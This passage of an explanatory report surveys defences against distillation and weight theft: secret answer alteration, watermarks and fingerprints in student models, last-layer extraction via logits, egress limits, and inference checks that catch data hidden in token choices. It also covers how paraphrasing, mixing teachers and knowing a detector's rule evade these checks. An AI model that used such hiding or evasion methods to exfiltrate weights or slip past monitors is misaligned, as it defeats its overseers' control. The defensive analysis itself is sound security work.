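Other defences disadvantage every customer, even when the developer has detected no attack. O’Shei objects to hiding reasoning because customers pay for those tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, since the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a customer could get no warning before an agent deletes their files. This objection seems strongest for agents that act without supervision, and the companies' tests of student models do not address it.

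### Secretly changing the answers

More controversially, the joint advisory recommends that AI companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, to make the data less useful to them. Attackers who receive an error know to try something else, but they may spend months training on slightly worse answers.

Secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers also harms customers who are wrongly flagged. If an operator handled 100 million innocent requests a day and secretly changed 0.1% of the answers, 100,000 answers a day would be wrong or weaker than they should be. A programmer might put the faulty code into a product, or a clinic might rely on a summary that left out something important. These customers wouldn't appeal, because they wouldn't know their answers had been changed. Without complaints to reveal its mistakes, the operator might conclude that the detector had hardly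 any false positives.

Because secret alteration does more harm to an innocent customer than a visible block, it also needs a higher precision to be worthwhile.

Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026, but aimed it at people developing rival frontier models and not specifically at distillers. In an announcement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective for such work without telling the user. The methods included modifying the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its safeguards against distillation, by contrast, were already visible to users.

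The company changed course the next day. In a statement that Willison quotes, it said that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. It explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and have very few false positives. It nevertheless called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should know which safeguards are in place.

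Three months later, the advisory recommended using roughly the same measure against distillers that Anthropic had just given up for a related purpose. The case for altering answers is somewhat better against distillers, since an operator might do so only for a network it has already linked to a rival laboratory, where precision should be high. The case is much weaker for accounts that have only set off a classifier.

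The alterations also have to get past the copier's checks. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for evaluating the quality of the data they collect and spotting countermeasures. For coding and mathematics, a copier can run the program or check the final answer, and discard what fails. An alteration subtle enough to pass may do little damage, particularly if the copier then applies reinforcement learning. The image-classifier defence D-ADD sends random labels to suspicious accounts, but a copier would immediately notice if a chatbot answered at random.

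### Doubts about the accusations

Developers can detect a distillation campaign more easily than they can show what it contributed to a rival's model. They can see which answers they sent, but cannot directly see whether the recipient trained on them or how much that training helped.

The joint advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate research method. If the accused companies defended it as ordinary practice, they would still not have answered the claims about fraudulent accounts and resellers. CyberScoop asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's accusation, but its article does not include a reply.

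Some critics have questioned the accusers' motives. TechInformed cites Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, who suggested that one reason for publishing the February accusations might have been to build a case against Chinese companies acquiring more chips. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports and argued for them in its disclosure. Fortune (2026) discussed the accusations alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who had alleged that it downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models. These are good reasons to want someone else to check the evidence, but they don't affect whether thousands of accounts shared payment methods.

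There is a separate dispute over how much Chinese LLMs depend on distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the central question about the February cases. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much a laboratory gained from distillation. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of the February total, yet DeepSeek is one of the best-known Chinese laboratories. A small set of well-chosen reasoning examples might help far more than 13 million routine coding answers, which might add little to what a laboratory could produce itself. Measuring the gain directly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused laboratory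 can do.

The advisory's list of copied models is also an unreliable guide to which data went into which model. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled the models on its list between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither can have contributed to the original R1, released in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account. These problems do not show that the campaigns never happened, and the companies' accounts of them are more specific.

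## Marks in outputs that reveal a copied model

A developer can hide a distinctive pattern in its model's answers and later check for it in a model suspected of being a copy. Google used a simple version of this method against a rival search engine in 2010.

### Google's test of Bing

Google became suspicious because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, did unusually well on rare misspellings. A Google search for "torsoraphy" returned results for "tarsorrhaphy", a kind of eye surgery. Bing did not correct the spelling, yet it listed the same Wikipedia page first. In October 2010 Google also noticed that the two engines' top ten results overlapped more than before.

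The overlap was weak evidence of copying, since two good search engines should often agree. Google therefore planted results that another engine would be unlikely to show unless it copied them. Search Engine Land's *Google*, the first news report of the test, says the company chose about 100 nonsense queries, such as "hiybbprqag", and forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each. The query did not appear on the page, according to Google's account, reported by CBS News.

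From 17 December, about 20 Google engineers ran these searches at home and clicked on the planted results. They used Microsoft's Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar switched on. By 31 December, Bing had begun to show some of the planted pages for the same queries. Google counted seven to nine, depending on when it checked.

Over 90% of the marks therefore did not appear, and Google did not know why. This hardly weakens the evidence, because Bing was very unlikely to match even one nonsense query to the same unrelated page by chance. But the low success rate meant Google needed many marks. If each had an independent 8% chance of appearing, ten marks would have had only a 57% chance of producing at least one match.

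Microsoft did not dispute Google's account in its first reply. Stefan Weitz, a director at Bing, wrote that Bing used many signals, one of which was click data from people who opted in to programs such as the toolbar. He called the experiment "a hack to confuse and manipulate some of these signals". Microsoft soon publicly denied copying any competitor's results. The dispute was therefore partly about whether learning from users' clicks on Google counts as copying, which planted results could not settle.

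The test could not measure how much Bing depended on Google. A search engine has almost no other information about a nonsense query, so Google's ranking could decide the result even if it had very little weight in ordinary searches. It is also less certain how the planted results reached Bing. A second set of planted results that nobody clicked on would have helped to show whether the data came through the browser, but Search Engine Land mentions no such comparison.

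### How a watermark passes from teacher to student

An AI developer could plant odd answers to nonsense questions, but a copier would collect them only by asking those questions. Google's engineers could avoid this problem by feeding the search results they had planted to Microsoft's software themselves. A watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in a model's outputs, works without the copier asking particular questions because it is present in nearly every long answer.

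In a common design, a program combines the last few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to pick a "green list", a pseudo-random fraction γ of the vocabulary. It then slightly raises the chance that the model's next token comes from this list. The list changes with every new combination of preceding tokens, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can rebuild each list and count the green tokens. If G of N tokens are green, the test statistic is

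z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would produce. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 100 tokens should contain about 25 green ones, give or take 4. A text with 50 has a z of 5.8, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a student trained on such text picks up some of the same preferences. They borrowed the word "radioactive" from earlier work on images to describe marked data that leaves a detectable trace in any model trained on it. Their teacher, a version of Meta's open model Llama 2, wrote 100,000 instructions with answers. They trained the student, an older Llama model, on mixtures containing between 0% and 100% marked text.

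The inherited preference is too weak to detect in a page of the student's writing, but it becomes clear over a large amount of text. Suppose the student picks green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%. In 1,000 tokens that is 10 extra green ones, well within ordinary variation. In 225,000 tokens it is 2,250 extra, which is 11 standard deviations above the expected count.

Sander and colleagues tested the student in two ways. With full access to the model, they fed it marked text and recorded which token it predicted as most likely at each position. The marked text contained the word sequences after which a preference should appear. With access only to the student's answers, they prompted it and scored about 600,000 of the 1.5 million tokens it generated. They also varied whether the teacher's owner had kept the answers that the copier collected. The p-value in the table is the probability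 of a result at least as extreme if the student had never trained on marked text.

| Access to the suspect model | Owner kept the copied answers | Marked share of training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | 1% | below 10^−30 |
| Written answers only | Yes | 1% | below 10^−10 |
| Full | No | 5% | below 10^−5 |
| Written answers only | No | 10% | about 10^−5 or below |

The difference between the "yes" and "no" rows is a reason to link accounts, as described in the previous section, even when it is too late to stop a campaign. An operator that has identified the copier's accounts can find the answers they received in its logs and test the suspect model on them. Only a small part of the test text needs to have been in the student's training data. The p-value was still below 10^−5 when only 0.1% of it had been.

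These p-values are trustworthy only if the test excludes repeated text, including text copied from the prompt. The prompts contain marked text, and any model tends to repeat phrases from its prompt, so an innocent student will write some green tokens by copying. When Sander and colleagues counted this repeated text, students that had never seen marked training data got an average p-value below 10^−30 in the test on written answers, so a developer who ran the test that way would falsely accuse innocent students. After the researchers excluded repeated sequences and those already in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of an innocent model.

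### The watermark in Claude

The watermarks now going into commercial models have a different main purpose. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says future Claude models will mark their text to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to label AI-generated content. Models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 must do so from the start, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and Anthropic is working on adding the mark to older ones.

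Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and uses in Gemini. A language model normally uses a random number to choose between equally good words. This method replaces the random number with one calculated from the secret key and the preceding words, rather than favouring a fixed list of tokens. Anthropic compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can check where they came from.

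Student models can inherit this kind of mark too. In *TextSeal*, a Meta paper on a new watermark, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write worked solutions to maths problems and trained a smaller model on about 2,000 of them. SynthID and two other watermarks left a clear trace in the student, with a p-value of 4 × 10^−110 for Meta's own method. Students trained on marked solutions improved about as much as those trained on unmarked ones. This is relevant to distillation campaigns, which often seek worked reasoning. But every training solution carried a mark. The researchers also had full access to the student and tested it on its own training text, which is the easiest case in the table above.

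The results are much worse when the tester has only the student's writing. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained students on 200,000 marked answers and then scored the students' responses to unrelated prompts. They detected the mark easily when SynthID calculated each choice from one preceding token, but found no sign of it in a million tokens when SynthID used two. A longer sequence of preceding tokens occurs less often in the training text, so the student has fewer chances to learn what follows it.

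Claude's watermark uses "a few words that come before", but Anthropic does not say how many. If it is more than one or two, such a test might well fail to detect a rival that trained on Claude's answers and offered only a chat service. Code is another weak point because, according to Anthropic, it often has to be exact and so carries less of the watermark than other text. Coding was a main target of MiniMax's campaign.

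### Paraphrased and mixed training data

A student is less likely to inherit a watermark if the copier rewrites the teacher's answers before training on them. Pan and colleagues did this with an ordinary paraphrasing model. KGW in the table is the kind of green-list watermark described above.

| Watermark | Preceding tokens used | Tokens tested | p-value, original answers | p-value, paraphrased answers |
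|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10^−79 | 1 × 10^−7 |
| KGW | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10^−23 | 0.86 |
| SynthID | 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10^−28 | 0.015 |

Only the first watermark remained convincing. A p-value of 0.015 would be weak evidence for a public accusation, especially if the developer making it had tested many models.

It is less clear how much paraphrasing reduces the copied model's performance. In tests by Pan and colleagues, students trained on paraphrases scored 15% to 32% lower on a conversation benchmark. *DistillGuard* tested paraphrasing as a defence, with the provider rewriting its own answers to make them less useful as training data, and found almost no effect. The student solved 69.4% of a set of competition maths problems after the heaviest rewriting and 67.8% without any. The two studies used different paraphrasing models, and a better one probably reduces performance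 less. It would be a mistake for a developer to assume that paraphrasing harms the student too much for a serious copier to use it.

Training a student on several teachers weakens each teacher's mark, even if the copier doesn't rewrite their answers. When two teachers with different watermarks each supplied half of a student's training answers, the p-values rose from about 10^−28 to 6 × 10^−9 for KGW and from 7 × 10^−11 to 0.003 for SynthID. Adding more teachers made the marks even harder to detect, while the student performed about as well. A copier may use several teachers simply because different models are good at different things. The US agencies' advisory lists both OpenAI and Anthropic models among those that DeepSeek allegedly copied.

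The tester can partly compensate by scoring more text. If mixing halves the excess of green tokens, four times as many tokens give the same z-score. But repeated sequences don't count, so additional text gradually stops adding new evidence, and Sander and colleagues found that their p-values levelled off. They also found that further training on human-written text weakened the mark without removing it. In a student whose first training data was 10% marked, the p-value rose from 10^−15 to 10^−8.

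### Fingerprints designed for distillation

Ordinary watermarks reach the student by accident. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed one for the purpose. A green-list watermark raises the score of every green token equally, including tokens so unlikely that the student would hardly ever write them. The new method uses a small stand-in model to estimate which tokens a student would learn most from. If the stand-in gives token t a probability q(t), and L is the total probability of all green tokens, the method changes the teacher's score for t in proportion to

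q(t) · (1 − L) if t is green, and −q(t) · L if it is not

Suppose the stand-in assigns probability 0.5 to "so", 0.3 to "then" and 0.2 to "thus", and that "so" and "thus" are green. This makes L 0.7, and the adjustments are +0.15 for "so", +0.06 for "thus" and −0.21 for "then". The adjustments are largest for likely words and close to zero for a green word to which the stand-in assigns almost no probability.

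To test a suspect, the owner measures its average probability g of choosing a green token over n different contexts. A cautious upper limit on the p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With γ = 0.5 and g = 0.52, 1,000 contexts give a p of 0.45, which is no evidence, and 10,000 give 0.0003.

When the teacher answered school maths problems equally well under both methods, the new fingerprint reached a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the green-list method. That is an improvement, but still modest evidence for an accusation of copying. Stronger settings give better evidence but make the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues tested mixtures of marked and unmarked training text at settings where the teacher solved only 52% of the problems with the new method and 47% with the old one. Both fingerprints weakened as the share of marked text fell.

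Because fingerprinting makes answers worse, Xu and colleagues expect developers to fingerprint only the answers sent to suspected copiers. Developers would have to identify those copiers with the detectors described in the previous two sections. If the detectors miss a copier's account, the answers sent to it carry no fingerprint, and if they flag an honest customer, that customer gets worse answers without being told.

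### A mark in grades alone

Some copiers use the teacher model only to grade answers that the student model writes, and they train the student to write answers that earn high grades. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude for grading. A watermark in the teacher's wording would not pass to such a student, because the student never trains on the teacher's text.

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the grades. The provider picks several features that can each take one of two forms in an answer, such as the style of quotation marks in code or one of two standard ways to solve a geometry problem, and secretly registers a preferred form of each. When a good enough answer shows one of these features, the grader adds 5% of the scale for the preferred form or subtracts 5% for the other. On a scale of 0 to 100, an answer worth 80 would get 85 or 75. Answers more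 than 10 points apart in quality always keep their order.

The student models acquired the preferences. With one registered feature, the share of answers in the preferred form rose by 6 to 65 percentage points. With four features at once, it rose by 8 to 15 points on average. In the final test, Li and colleagues detected all eight marked models, and all 40 models trained without the marked grades stayed below the threshold.

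The perfect score is less secure than it looks, because by the rule of thumb used earlier, no false alarms among 40 innocent models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 7.5%. The secret also has only 16 possible combinations (four features with two forms each), so an innocent model could easily share all the registered preferences, whereas it has almost no chance of producing a nine-digit canary by accident. Li and colleagues deal with this by comparing the suspect with a pool of models known to be innocent. Reaching a p-value of 1% takes about 100 such models, and they have to be similar enough to the suspect for the comparison to be fair.

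### Fake tools in Claude Code

Planted content can also spoil a copier's data. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The company confirmed the leak to Axios and blamed human error in packaging a release (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026).

A software developer who read Claude Code's code, alex000kim (2026), found a setting that makes the program ask Anthropic's server to add decoy tool definitions to the model's instructions. A tool definition describes an action the model can request, such as opening a file. If a rival records the traffic between Claude Code and the server to train its own model, the recordings will include tools that do not exist. The security company Trend Micro describes the code the same way.

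The setting's name includes the words "anti-distillation", so the purpose is fairly clear. In its statement to Axios, Anthropic confirmed the leak but did not discuss the decoys. Anthropic could also turn the setting on or off, so its presence in the code doesn't show how many sessions received fake tools or whether those tools harmed anyone's training data.

Such decoys could in principle also provide evidence of copying. If a rival's model tried to use a tool that existed only as a decoy, it would probably have learned the name from recorded Claude Code traffic. The name would have to be unusual, because a made-up tool called "search_files" could turn up anywhere. A randomly drawn name would allow the same calculation as a canary. But the tool definitions are in the model's instructions, so a copier who trains only on its answers may never teach the student model the names, especially if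 Claude correctly ignores the fake tools. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that Anthropic looks for the names in other companies' models.

### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

People often suspect distillation when one company's model introduces itself as another's. Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which some models had "identity characteristics strikingly similar to those of the original providers", and note that particular claims are contested.

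A model's claim to be ChatGPT doesn't prove that it was copied, because a model can learn to say this without any distillation campaign. The public web contains a vast number of conversations in which an assistant says that it is ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages may say the same when asked its name. Developers have also published models and datasets built from ChatGPT's answers, and a model can learn the habit from those.

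Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of distilled models and 20% of other recent models sometimes give the teacher's name. Giving the name is then only three times as common among distilled models, so seeing it would raise a 50% suspicion of distillation to 75%. For Google's planted results the ratio was enormous, because a search engine that wasn't copying Google had almost no chance of producing them.

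A model that rarely gives the wrong name for itself may still do so if someone asks often enough, and a screenshot of that answer doesn't show how many attempts it took. A copied model may also give the right name, because its developer can delete the teacher's name from the training data or tell the model what to call itself.

A similar writing style is weak evidence for the same reasons. It can justify a proper test but cannot replace one, as was true of the growing overlap between Google's and Bing's search results.

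### Who collected the answers

Even a very small p-value is evidence only that some of the suspect model's training data came from the marked model. Sander and colleagues point out that this can happen unintentionally, for example when people paid to write training examples use ChatGPT. If contractors wrote a tenth of a company's examples with a watermarked model, the company's own model could be flagged by the test even though nobody there meant to copy anything.

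This explanation is especially plausible for Claude's watermark because the watermark is the same for every customer. Anthropic says it cannot be traced to a person or organisation. As more marked text reaches the public web, more developers will collect some of it by accident. A developer that watermarks its outputs could use a separate key for accounts it has linked to a suspected campaign. A match with that key would be much harder to explain by web pages or careless contractors, though someone could still have resold the answers. The separate key would also put a mark in those customers' text that identifies their group, which Anthropic tells its customers the present watermark does not do.

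As with a canary, the owner would need to show that it had fixed the key in advance.

Testing also requires access to the suspected model. When Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training, so outsiders could not have checked it for a watermark. If a company uses a copied model only internally, the model may never be tested. If the company sells access without publishing the weights, the owner of the original has to send thousands of prompts and collect the answers, which the company's monitoring may flag as attempted distillation.

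## Detecting the theft of weights

Distillation copies a model's abilities but not its weights. An attacker who wants the weights can try to calculate some of them from the model's outputs, or break into the servers and copy the files. Calculating them leaves traces in customer traffic but has recovered only a small part of any commercial model's weights, while a break-in can yield all of them.

### Why output scores reveal the last layer

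Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores from an internal list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The final layer is a table of weights W, with one row for each token and h columns:

scores = W · (internal list)

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. In a toy model with five tokens and a width of 2, every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two columns of W, so the lists lie in a two-dimensional subspace. Anyone who has seen two lists that aren't multiples of each other can write every later list as a mixture of those two, which reveals that the width is 2.

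*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this to measure commercial models. In a test on an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent lists grew with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, then stopped. The lists also reveal the final layer, W, but not exactly, because an outsider learns only W·G, where G is an unknown h × h table that mixes W's columns. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains a refinement that narrows G to a rotation or reflection.

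Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, in this form for under $20. They found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work and helped confirm the results.

The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, 0.4% of the total. In the version with 7 billion weights, it makes up 1.9%. A thief with only this layer can't run the model, because the earlier layers produce the internal list that the final layer needs as input.

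### The traffic that weight recovery leaves

The commercial services returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, rather than full lists of scores. They also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a setting called logit bias. Combining these features over many queries revealed the missing scores. If each query reveals one new score, measuring a width of 2,048 takes at least 2,048 scores for each of 2,048 prompts, or about 4.2 million queries. Fewer queries are needed if each returns several scores.

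An operator could look for accounts that send the same prompt thousands of times with different logit-bias settings. Few honest customers would do this, so the check would probably raise few false alarms.

Providers instead mostly removed the features that the attack needs. OpenAI and Google changed their services after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a probability only for the chosen token and no longer offer logit bias. Researchers still study less restricted services, such as those in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), which return several top scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues,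 2026) proposes defences against the 2024 attack for providers that want to keep returning scores.

Ellis and colleagues showed that the restricted services still reveal facts about a model's design, though their method recovers no weights. On 32 open models, they estimated the width with an average error of 23% and got it exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion weights, their estimates of the number of layers and the total number of weights were off by about 53% on average.

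Their attack is also conspicuous. It needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of weights, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Even at 100 tokens per request, the attack would take 2 billion requests, more than 100 times the number of exchanges in the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026. The prompts include odd mixtures of emoji, Braille and other scripts, which make the next token hard to predict, and the attacker samples each prompt many times. However, the part of the method that measures response times would be much easier to miss because it uses only 10 million tokens.

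Attackers can extract some information with so few queries that monitoring is unlikely to detect them. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, describes a tool that can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight interactions.

Researchers have made progress in recovering actual weights, but in more artificial settings. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered a small model's entire output layer, up to an unknown mixing, from the returned tokens alone. They also describe a way to reorder the arithmetic that removes part of the leak. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) recovers the effective weights of one complete block, the unit that language models repeat many times. But the attacker could query that block directly, knew its design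 and received very precise outputs. A chatbot's customers see only the output of dozens of blocks, computed in low-precision arithmetic. Neither result suggests that customers can recover a whole commercial model.

### Levels of security against intruders

RAND published an influential report on protecting weight files in 2024, partly to give developers and policymakers a common vocabulary. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the levels as follows.

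| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state-level attackers |
| 5 | Most of those attackers' top-priority operations |

In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few were perhaps starting on level 4. The speaker stressed that companies don't state their level publicly, so the estimate is one person's guess. If it is right, many developers could not reliably stop a determined insider.

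### Alarms on outgoing data

Weight files are large compared with the text a model sends out, which gives defenders an advantage. Suppose a model's files take up one terabyte, and the service sends out one terabyte of text a day from 1,000 servers. Each server then normally sends one gigabyte a day, so the files equal 1,000 days of one server's output.

An intruder copying one terabyte of weight files from a server at 10 gigabits per second would need about 13 minutes. An alarm set at twice the server's normal daily volume of outgoing data would go off after at most two gigabytes, or 0.2% of the files. But people rarely respond within 13 minutes, so the alarm should cut the connection automatically. A fixed limit on outgoing data would also stop the transfer without waiting for someone to decide.

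Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, recommend such limits. They say that Anthropic uses them, citing its May 2025 security announcement. They also recommend letting a message leave only if it answers a customer's request.

Legitimate transfers can also set off volume alarms. When a company moves a new model to another data centre, it sends out the kind of file the alarm is meant to catch. These transfers are rare and planned, so staff can approve them in advance, but an insider might try to get a theft approved as a routine transfer.

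An intruder who controls many servers can make the increase in each one's traffic much smaller. If all 1,000 servers each leaked a thousandth of the files over 100 days, each server's traffic would rise by only 1%, which is hard to distinguish from daily changes in demand. An intruder can also hide data inside the model's ordinary answers without increasing their volume.

### Decoy weight files and credentials

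A company can plant a fake weight file among the real ones, or a fake access key for the weight store. An alarm on the key could warn the company before anyone steals any weights.

The experiments described earlier used fake machines, passwords and documents, so they did not measure how often either decoy would detect weight theft. Rinberg and colleagues' recommended defences include encryption, access control and monitoring, but not decoys.

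Decoy weight files seem most useful against outsiders in the early stages of a break-in. An outsider exploring a storage system might well copy a file with the right name and size. An intruder who already controls a server running the model has much less reason to, because that server has to load the real weights. An insider may know which file is real. If the company exempts its backup software from the decoy's alarm, an intruder who can read the list of exemptions learns which file to avoid.

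### Checking answers against the model

To detect data hidden in answers, Rinberg and colleagues propose running the model again. The computer generates the model's random choices between tokens from a starting number called a seed. Someone with the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which answer the server should have sent. Their system works in four steps:

1. The service records every prompt, answer and seed.
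2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the model on each prompt and answer together, and calculates which token the model should have picked at every position.
4. Staff investigate if the answers differ too much from what the model should have written.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the computer can process all the positions at once. Checking only a random sample, as in step 2, reduces that time further. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, although the system still has to recognise it.

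Recalculating an answer doesn't always reproduce it, even if no one has tampered with it. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the choice between two tokens with almost equal scores. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. The model continued in two different ways at about 5% of the points in the answers.

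An intruder can hide data in these variations. If the checker would accept any of k tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ k bits, so one acceptable token carries nothing and eight carry at most three bits. Without a check, the intruder could send any token in the vocabulary, which carries about 16 bits.

The checker classifies a token as safe if rounding could plausibly explain it, suspicious if rounding is an implausible explanation but the token is among the model's eight highest-scoring choices, and dangerous otherwise. Rinberg and colleagues report that, on a model with 30 billion weights, the checker reduces the hidden data an intruder can send to below 0.5% of the unrestricted amount, making theft at least 200 times slower.

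The table applies several rates to the service above. At an assumed four bytes of text per token, each server sends 250 million tokens a day, and the thief needs 8 trillion bits.

| Hidden bits per token | Time using one server | Time using all 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (no check) | 5.5 years | 2 days |
| 0.08 (0.5% of 16) | 1,100 years | 13 months |
| 0.03 | 2,900 years | 3 years |

The factor of 200 overstates the benefit in practice, because it is calculated for an intruder who replaces every answer with gibberish, which customers would notice at once. Readable answers leave far fewer choices for each token, so an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would already have needed much more than two days.

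The limit also depends on the operator counting suspicious tokens. Rinberg and colleagues chose settings at which fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens are suspicious. An intruder could send many more suspicious tokens, each carrying up to three bits, and exceed the limit if the operator didn't notice. Rinberg and colleagues leave the rule for combining tokens to each operator.

The paper gives the per-token false positive rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in the main text. In an honest answer of 500 tokens, the first rate would produce up to five false flags on average. The second would produce about one false flag in every 20 such answers. Both rates are too high to treat every flagged token as an alarm.

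The system also relies on intruders being unable to alter the records, the seeds or the checking server, or to predict which answers it will check. It doesn't detect data hidden in the timing of answers or weights copied from a backup.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, the rule raised a false alarm on 98% to 100% of honest sequences. It never caught an intruder who hid data without knowing the seeds. This intruder used only high-scoring tokens, which the checker classed as suspicious rather than dangerous, whereas rounding errors in honest answers occasionally produced dangerous tokens.

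Their own detector checks each whole answer for mismatches at positions where the model's first choice was well ahead of the second, since rounding rarely causes those. Flagging every answer with a mismatch would not work, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model.

The detector keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After each answer it calculates

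new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ(A − q))

where A is 1 if the answer contains a telling mismatch and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers do, and λ sets the size of the steps. Suppose q is 5% and λ is 5. An answer with a telling mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.75, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.75. If 5% of answers have such a mismatch, these effects cancel out on average. If an intruder raises the share to 30%, the evidence typically passes 200 after about 16 answers, and the detector raises an alarm.

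For honest traffic, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating q raises this limit to 1 in 100. With an ordinary test, the chance of a false alarm would grow each time an operator repeated it.

The detector caught every sequence from intruders who did not know the seeds, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. Intruders who knew the seeds could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied, which slowed them down but made them harder to catch.

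| Model | Hidden bits per token | Sequences caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models produced more large mismatches in honest use, which helped the intruder hide. But the test may understate what an operator could detect. If a server's answers averaged 500 tokens, it would send 250 of them in under a minute, while a theft at these rates takes years. The researchers also estimated q from only 125 honest answers. Their formula gives a q of 5.6% even to a type of mismatch that never appeared in those answers, and an operator with millions of honest answers could set it far lower.

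The 1% limit holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to estimate q. Each major change requires a new estimate and brings another 1% risk of a false alarm. With one detector on each of 1,000 servers, the company could expect up to ten false alarms between changes. If one server was leaking weights and its detector caught the leak, precision could be as low as 9%. Even then, taking a server offline for inspection is justified if stopping a theft prevents more than ten times the harm of a needless interruption.

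A small secret can leak long before any of these detectors has enough evidence. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Anyone who already had an encrypted backup of the weights could then decrypt it without taking anything else from the server. Rinberg and colleagues therefore recommend protecting such keys in hardware, and restricting and logging every attempt to restore a backup.

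## Attackers who know about the detector

In the last experiment above, the intruders who knew the seeds were much harder to catch than those who did not. Anyone who knows that a detector exists can try to find out what sets it off, then avoid doing that. The argument that this defeats detection has four premises:

1. The attacker can learn the detector's rule, or enough of it to predict alarms.
2. The attacker can make queries resemble those of honest customers.
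3. The attacker can spread the queries over many identities.
4. After all this, the attacker still gets what they wanted.

There is good evidence that attackers can often disguise their activity and spread it out. It is less clear whether they still get what they want, because disguising the activity usually takes more queries or money, or lowers the quality of what they extract.

### Learning the rule

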